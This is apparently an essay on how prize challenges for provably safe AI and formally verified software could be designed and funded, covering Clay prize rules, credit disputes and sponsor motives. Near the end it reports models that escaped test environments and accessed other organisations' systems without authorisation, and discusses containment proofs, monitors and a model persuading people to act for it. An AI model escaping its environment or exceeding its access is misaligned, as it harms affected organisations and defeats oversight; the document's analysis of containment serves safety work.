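Because people's behaviour is especially hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that the world model can list a range of things a person might do, with the verifier required to prove safety for each of them. This avoids false precision but can make useful systems impossible to approve. If a model of a street lets pedestrians step out at any moment, the only provably safe car may be one that barely moves. Narrowing the range makes a useful proof possible but brings back the risk that somebody does something the model left out.

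A competition makes weak definitions of safety more dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for harm may match people's judgements in normal use, then fail once a system optimises for it. Teams competing for a large prize would look for the easiest way to satisfy the proxy. Dalrymple and colleagues counter that other approaches to AI safety mostly need formal objectives too, and that better AI can help by criticising specifications or finding cases where two versions disagree. This should make omissions easier to find, but people would still have to decide which version they want.

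The two sides agree much more on narrow targets. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything people want in every context. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties. Their near-term suggestions include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. A proof about the synthesiser could cover a list of sequences, and biologists would judge whether the list was long enough.

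Within about two years, a challenge could judge software properties of this kind, including whether an AI agent can escape the limits a verified program places on it. With five years and enough access to real equipment, it could judge a controller for one well-understood physical system, as long as outsiders tested the world model. Until someone finds a definition of harm that people can validate, there is no comparable way to judge whether a general AI model is harmless, however long the challenge runs, so a sponsor should leave that goal out of the conditions for winning.

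### Who wins when an AI does the work

Even a correct proof can leave the organiser unsure whom to pay. The Clay institute has this problem with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and said, "We haven't decided" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

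The Clay Mathematics Institute rules let a prize go to one person or be split among several solvers. They don't mention AI or specify whether a company could count as a person, although a reference to solvers' heirs suggests that the drafters had humans in mind. The institute must consider whether a solution depended crucially on earlier published insights, and it can include the people who published them in the award. If it can't decide who deserves credit, it may give no prize.

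The rules also require publication in a suitable refereed outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute can relax the conditions on the outlet if experts advise that a solution is likely to be correct, but the two-year wait still applies. The Lean community certified the Riemann proof in one day, but Clay could not have awarded the prize before 20 November 2028, even if a journal had published the proof on the day it was announced.

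Clay doesn't regard that certification as enough. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, acknowledges that formal verification was far less developed when Clay wrote the rules. But Clay stands by their underlying principles, which it describes as correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. In September, Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) had described the process as "deliberately unhurried". In Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), Princeton mathematician Peter Sarnak similarly calls the hypothesis "verified" but reserves "theorem" for results that people can understand and explain in a lecture.

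That standard suits a prize meant to advance human mathematics. But someone relying on a verified parser doesn't need to understand the proof, as long as the checker is sound and people understand the specification. A safety challenge could therefore pay as soon as the checker accepts a proof of the organiser's specification. If a team wrote its own specification, the organiser could hold back part of the prize for six months while outsiders looked for gaps in it.

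The Navier–Stokes result raised harder questions about access and credit. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises a statement by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. According to the statement, he and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year. They used Claude and also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI started its own attempt after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. It offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write a paper about its result, but it would not include Alpöge as an author because he worked for a competitor.

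Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's sessions and said he got no answer. He made no accusation. OpenAI later said that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its public release and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use had helped improve its models, according to The Pioneer. OpenAI said it would not claim the $1 million, but Clay may still consider the solution, because it accepts no direct submissions and decides for itself which published solutions to consider.

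A new challenge needs a clause on model access to prevent such disputes. Sarnak worries that companies could decide what counts as a theorem because only they have the machines. The simplest rule would limit the main ranking to entries using models that were available to every entrant at least a month before the final, and rank entries using unreleased models separately. Any company supplying models would have to agree not to train on the entrants' work or let its own team see it. The same restriction should cover the organiser's drafts, because a competing company could otherwise see hidden problems written with its model.

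The rules should credit a winning entry to the registered team and make that team responsible for it, however much of the work an AI did, so that judges don't have to measure the human contribution. Teams should declare their models, computing costs and earlier sources, and employers should agree before the start how they will divide any prize. Teams could also lodge dated fingerprints of their drafts, which are short codes computed from the files that reveal nothing about the contents. These would later prove that a team had a particular draft on a particular date, but not that a rival hadn't found the idea independently. A panel should have to resolve disputes by a fixed deadline, because a safety sponsor can't leave the prize money unawarded for years.

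The clause on open release should treat proofs and models separately. Anyone can recheck a proof if the team publishes the specification, code, complete proof and exact version of the checker, even if the model that wrote the proof stays secret. Rerunning the search that found the proof also requires access to the model. A sponsor that mainly wants trustworthy software can therefore accept a closed model. One that wants to spread the ability to build such software should require an open model and define "open" before anyone enters.

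## Why each sponsor would or would not pay

Researchers have proposed challenges for provably safe AI since at least 2023, but no agency, donor or company appears to have publicly pledged money for one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that proofs are the only path to controlling AI as capable as people, and ended with a list of challenge problems for readers to take up, but offered no prize money. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) also offered no prize money for the 14 projects it suggested, which included a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked, small networks with proofs covering everything from hardware to software, and a prize system for producing the parts of a guaranteed-safe system.

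*AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026), the most recent general case for such prizes, names no sponsor either. OscarD doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment precisely enough for a technical prize, but is more hopeful about hardware for checking what a data centre is computing. OscarD also suggests a contest in which a weak AI model has to catch harmful actions by a stronger one.

A bill in the US Congress comes closest to offering public money. The *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Cory Booker, 2026) would have the National Science Foundation (NSF) run AI competitions with prizes of at least $1 million each. The bill's summary lists cybersecurity and explainability among the topics, but not proofs of safety. NSF would choose the specific challenges, so it could pick one about proofs. The minimum prize would cover the $1 million purse of the $4 million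 leaderboard, but not the other $3 million.

The table sets out what each kind of sponsor would probably want. The amounts are judgements based on past commitments.

| Sponsor | What it wants | What it could sign for | Usual terms | What would make it stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA and similar agencies | Use in defence or infrastructure | Tens of millions of dollars over several years | Open-source code, payments for adoption | No likely user, or industry can already do the work |
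| ARIA | Evidence that something new is possible | A few million pounds per team until late 2027 | Public proofs, mostly UK work | Someone else will do it anyway |
| Philanthropists | Open tools and neglected research | $0.1 million to $5 million per grant, more through a pool | Open release | The goal is outside the donor's field, or companies already pay for it |
| AI companies | Publicity, customers, training tasks, credibility | Tens of millions in credits, a few million in cash | Use of their own models | A rival might win |

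### DARPA needs a user and a hard problem

DARPA already favours proofs, and in a 2026 solicitation it called formal methods its "preferred method" for making military software resilient. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025) describes an accelerator meant to start the widespread adoption of formal methods, and MeriTalk reports that DARPA is promoting them with each branch of the armed forces.

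Its terms put a lot of weight on adoption. Finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge had to publish their code to collect their prize money. DARPA then offered them $10,000 at a time for putting their systems to work on critical infrastructure software, up to $200,000 per team. With seven finalists, the most it could pay is

$$7 \times \$200{,}000 = \$1.4 \text{ million},$$

which is exactly the extra sum it announced. DARPA will therefore pay the full amount only if every finalist finds enough users. CLARA, its programme on high-assurance AI, has a similar rule about code. According to Granted AI, a funding-information site, teams can receive up to $2 million and must release their software under a permissive open-source licence.

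DARPA could lose interest once a problem looks solved. Kathleen Fisher, who then headed its information office and now runs ARIA, said after the final that DARPA had taken the "technical miracle off the table". Verifying ordinary software may soon look solved too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections, down to the machine instructions.

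A challenge that asked for more libraries like these would probably be too easy for DARPA. One about old military systems would suit it better, because few people have their documentation and a failed proof could reveal a real weakness. DARPA's *Approaches for Software Resilience and Assurance via Formal Methods* (2026) asked companies and universities for approaches that fit mission needs, costs and a system's life cycle, which suggests that the agency is now as interested in practical obstacles as in the proofs.

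The $28 million blue-team challenge would cost slightly less than the AI Cyber Challenge's prize money, so DARPA could plausibly pay for it alone. The $83 million national challenge would need the commitment of a major programme.

### ARIA's deadline comes too soon

According to Ammann's plan, an ARIA programme has to meet three tests. It should change people's view of what is possible or valuable, it could bring very large social and economic returns, and it would be unlikely to succeed without ARIA. For applications, she looks for problems where mature systems could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

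A public challenge would meet the first test well. Ammann hopes that working systems with quantitative guarantees will change what people in AI safety, engineering and standards bodies believe is achievable. One result that everyone can compare might change their beliefs more than eight separate projects would.

Safeguarded AI ends in late 2027, and even the leaderboard would not produce a result until October 2028 if fundraising began in January 2027, so ARIA would need an extension or a new programme. It would also have to show that nobody else would do the work, a test that the cancelled £18 million award failed. Verifying ordinary software now fails the same test, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind are doing it without ARIA's money. A power grid controller is a better candidate because it needs years of modelling with data that AI companies don't have.

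### What donors would fund

Renaissance Philanthropy looks for neglected work that could advance a whole field, and a free library of specifications for software safety would qualify. But XTX Markets, which has committed more than £350 million to charities since 2020, focuses its giving on mathematics education and research. Tom Kalil, Renaissance Philanthropy's chief executive, says the mathematics fund is inspiring other fields, including computer science, to invest more in formalisation. A separate fund for software therefore seems more realistic than redirecting the mathematics fund.

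Safety donors, by contrast, fund the right subject, but usually through grants rather than prizes. The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences funds the 2026 Science of Trustworthy AI programme. According to a notice from Oregon State University, the programme offers grants of up to $1 million, or of $1 million to $5 million and sometimes more, lasting one to three years. One of the larger grants could pay for the entire leaderboard. But the programme prefers joint proposals from several laboratories, and a prize gives laboratories a reason to keep their findings from one another.

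People whose wealth is in AI shares may find prizes more attractive than grants, as OscarD points out, because they can keep the money invested until somebody wins. In the national challenge, the purse would fall due about four years after the end of fundraising. If a donor's investments grew by 19% a year, they would double in that time:

$$\frac{\$15 \text{ million}}{1.19^4} \approx \$7.5 \text{ million}.$$

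A donor could then cover the $15 million purse with half that sum today. The saving applies only to the purse, which is 18% of the budget, because teams need their stipends much earlier. It depends on the shares continuing to rise. If they fell, teams could lose the prize they had worked for, so the organiser should insist on a binding promise of the full amount.

Some donors who worry about advanced AI might also refuse because they want AI development to slow down, and a prize for better proof-writing would reward general progress in AI reasoning too.

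### Why companies would rather publish their own proofs

Companies that fund cash prizes can choose contests that promote their products. Glitchwire (2026) reports that Google is backing a $2 million competition with XPRIZE called Build with Gemini, named after Google's own model. The money goes to 25 winners who create AI businesses within 90 days. Each new business is a potential customer, so Google benefits from the entrants as well as the publicity.

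Companies can get attention for proofs more simply by running their own projects. Anthropic worked on the 123 libraries with an outside partner, Theorem, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. It said it did this because AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer enough. Anthropic chose the targets and the publication date, and it could present the result as its own model's achievement. If it had spent the same money on a public challenge, a rival might have won.

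When a company writes both the specification and the proof, though, customers and regulators have to ask whether it chose an easy target. A good result in an independent challenge would be more convincing, but a company can get most of that benefit by entering a challenge that others have funded.

### Secure software and safe AI

All these sponsors would find it easier to fund secure software or mathematics than the guarantees about advanced AI that Dalrymple and colleagues want. Secure software has users and mathematics has clear problems, but no one has yet specified what it means for a general model to be harmless.

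Goldhaber and Omohundro argue that secure software is a step towards safe AI. They expect powerful AI to make attacks on power grids, banks and communications much easier. Fixing security holes would limit the harm people could do by misusing AI, and what an AI system could do if it escaped human control. More ambitious safeguards also depend on secure software. For example, they imagine processors that run only AI models with approved limits, but an attacker who could replace the processor's software could remove those limits. They also think a serious AI-powered attack would create sudden demand for secure systems, so it would help to have working examples ready.

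In the discussion below their article, a researcher who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replied that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it. The researcher asked how a specification for a biology laboratory could prevent dangerous outcomes without blocking valuable research that uses similar methods. Another reader pointed out that proving a voting system correct would not stop somebody from using AI to make a biological weapon.

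The same researcher offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, against projects on the list such as the unpickable lock, with the result due by the end of 2026. The lock is a good test of the disagreement because it needs a mathematical model of metal parts, a definition of picking that covers tools nobody has invented, and a factory that makes the lock exactly as modeled. A proof assistant can help with the first two only after people have decided what to include, and it cannot check whether the factory's locks match the model.

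Events since 2024 support parts of both arguments. Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates within about two years, and AI has gone well past that. But definitions of harm and models of the physical world haven't improved nearly as fast. Better proofs have made secure software much cheaper but haven't solved the problems specific to advanced AI.

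The two goals overlap where an AI system's safety depends on the ordinary software around it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their environments. A challenge could ask teams to build a test environment and prove that, whatever the model inside does,

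$$\text{for every message } m \text{ that leaves the environment,} \quad \text{destination}(m) \in A,$$

where $A$ is a list of approved addresses. The proof would not help if an engineer put the wrong address on the list, if an approved server forwarded messages elsewhere, or if the model persuaded a person to act for it. It also wouldn't make the model harmless. But companies have an obvious need for such software, agencies could use it to test models themselves, and donors could require that it be open. It is probably the AI safety target with the best chance of attracting money from all of them.

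### When a sponsor also competes and supplies the models

An AI company could sponsor a challenge, enter it and sell models to the other teams. As a sponsor, it could press for problems that suit its own system. As a supplier, it could keep its best model for its own team, limit how fast rivals can work or learn about their methods from logs of their queries. The AI Cyber Challenge largely avoided this conflict of interest because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied models but had no teams in the final.

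| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund run by a public body | One donor choosing who gets the money | Donors may all prefer targets that won't embarrass them |
| Independent judges | A sponsor favouring its own team | Judges may rely on AI companies for jobs or research money |
| Rules published before entry | Late changes that help one team | The original rules may already help one team |
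| Equal model access | A supplier reserving its best model for itself | The supplier still knows the model better than anyone |

The Alignment Project, the research fund that OpenAI and others support through UK AISI, is an example of a pool. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and chose 60 with the help of expert reviewers and a moderation board. A company would find it hard to steer money to a favoured team through that many steps. Independent judges could also make company money more acceptable to researchers. OscarD notes that some researchers risk their reputations by taking money from employees of AI companies, and that clear criteria and outside judges would reduce this risk.

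The NSF bill would let companies contribute to the prizes but forbid the agency from considering their support when choosing winners. In a proof challenge, the choice of winners is already the hardest decision to influence, because a proof assistant checks the entries. A company would gain more by influencing the choice of specifications or seeing them early, so public or philanthropic money should pay the people who write them. If a sponsor's own team takes part, the organiser can publish its score outside the prize ranking, as happened with OpenAI's run in the mathematical olympiad prize.

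Equal access to strong models is the next priority, since a team without one has little chance however fair the judges are. Pooling matters less for a small leaderboard, where setting up a joint fund could be more trouble than the conflict it prevents.

### How sponsors could split the cost

Two sponsors with different purposes can share a competition, as DARPA and ARPA-H did with the AI Cyber Challenge. ARPA-H joined in March 2024, the year after DARPA launched it. According to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, ARPA-H contributed $20 million for prizes and for getting the teams' technology into use. The agency also helped shape the competition to cover weaknesses that matter to hospitals.

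The partnership suited both agencies because hospitals run on much of the same open-source software as other critical infrastructure, so neither agency had to accept a different technical goal. Andrew Carney worked for both as programme manager, so teams did not have to satisfy two sets of officials. Sponsors of a proof challenge could also share a goal and a manager, but the second sponsor would need to join before the organiser wrote the specifications, because choosing a hospital's software at the start is much easier than adapting a finished set of problems to it.

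For the $28 million blue-team challenge, each sponsor could pay for the part that best fits its usual terms:

| Sponsor | What it would pay for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Stipends, red team, administration and adoption | $14.6 million |
| Philanthropists | Specification review and purse | $4.0 million |
| AI companies | Computing | $9.4 million |

The agency's share would be about half the purse of the AI Cyber Challenge. The philanthropists' share would be within the range of one large Schmidt Sciences grant, and they would keep $2.5 million if no team earned the bonus. The companies could pay in credits, but several would have to take part so that teams could choose between models.

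Sponsors of all these kinds, including ARIA, Schmidt Sciences and the AI companies, already contribute to the Alignment Project. But they have not agreed on a common technical target, which a challenge would require. A fund can satisfy its donors by supporting 60 different projects, while a challenge may have only one goal and one deadline.

### Promises to buy

A sponsor could promise to buy verified software instead of offering a prize. Economists call this an advance market commitment. The buyer agrees beforehand to pay a set price for a set quantity of any product that meets the specification. OscarD suggests one for devices that would stop data centres from training new AI models but still let them run finished ones.

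A team that would spend $c$ on development, with a probability $q$ of success, needs orders that bring in at least $c/q$ more than they cost to supply. If the team would spend $2 million and has a 50% chance, it needs $4 million, which would take a hundred hospitals each paying $40,000 above the cost of supplying them. Unlike a prize sponsor, these buyers pay only for software they install, so the supplier has a reason to make it easy to use and keep it working.

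The hospitals probably couldn't make that promise themselves. Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H told DARPA's podcast that a third of US hospitals are at risk of bankruptcy. A government or a large donor would have to back the orders, and the promise would have to hold through changes in budgets and leadership.

US defence policy is moving in this direction. The Senate Armed Services Committee has directed the Secretary of Defense to develop a strategy on formal methods. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes an executive order of June 2026 that calls for hardening government and private computer systems against outside threats. Neither requires verified software, and an agency could instead harden its systems by patching them faster.

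### Whether the White House Accord creates demand

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI, on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their models through internal controls and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor would also assess the controls, and an independent board committee would oversee the whole process. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

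In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for the technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold the board reviews by the same day. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

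One of the promised controls closely resembles the verified test environment. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could recheck a proof of such a control in hours, without trusting the company's own tests.

But the companies set the January deadline only 59 days in advance, and the quickest challenge would take 22 months. They will therefore have to base the first standards on methods they already use, and they have little reason to require proofs of themselves. So far, the accord has created demand for auditors but not for proofs. Later versions of the standards are a better opportunity for proofs, because the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that laws might eventually follow.

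A draft bill could go further. Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as acceptable when safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking account of the probability and size of both. If the expected benefits are worth $G$ and a catastrophe would cost $H$, its probability $p$ would have to satisfy

$$p < \frac{G}{H}.$$

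For a catastrophe 10,000 times as large as the expected benefits, the limit on $p$ would be 0.01%. If a verifier produced a sound upper bound on $p$, regulators could compare it with that limit, so a law like this could create demand for guaranteed safe AI. Without a validated world model, though, developers would have to rely on expert estimates, and if regulators accepted those, developers would lose most of their incentive to pay for anything better.

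Auditors and regulators also need to know that a proof applies to the system a company is running. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems, along with letting outsiders check a proof without seeing confidential details. A challenge could make both part of the task by requiring each team to hand its system to an auditor who had no part in building it. If the auditor could confirm that the running software matched the proof, companies could use the result to meet the accord's third commitment, and would have a better reason to help pay for the challenge.
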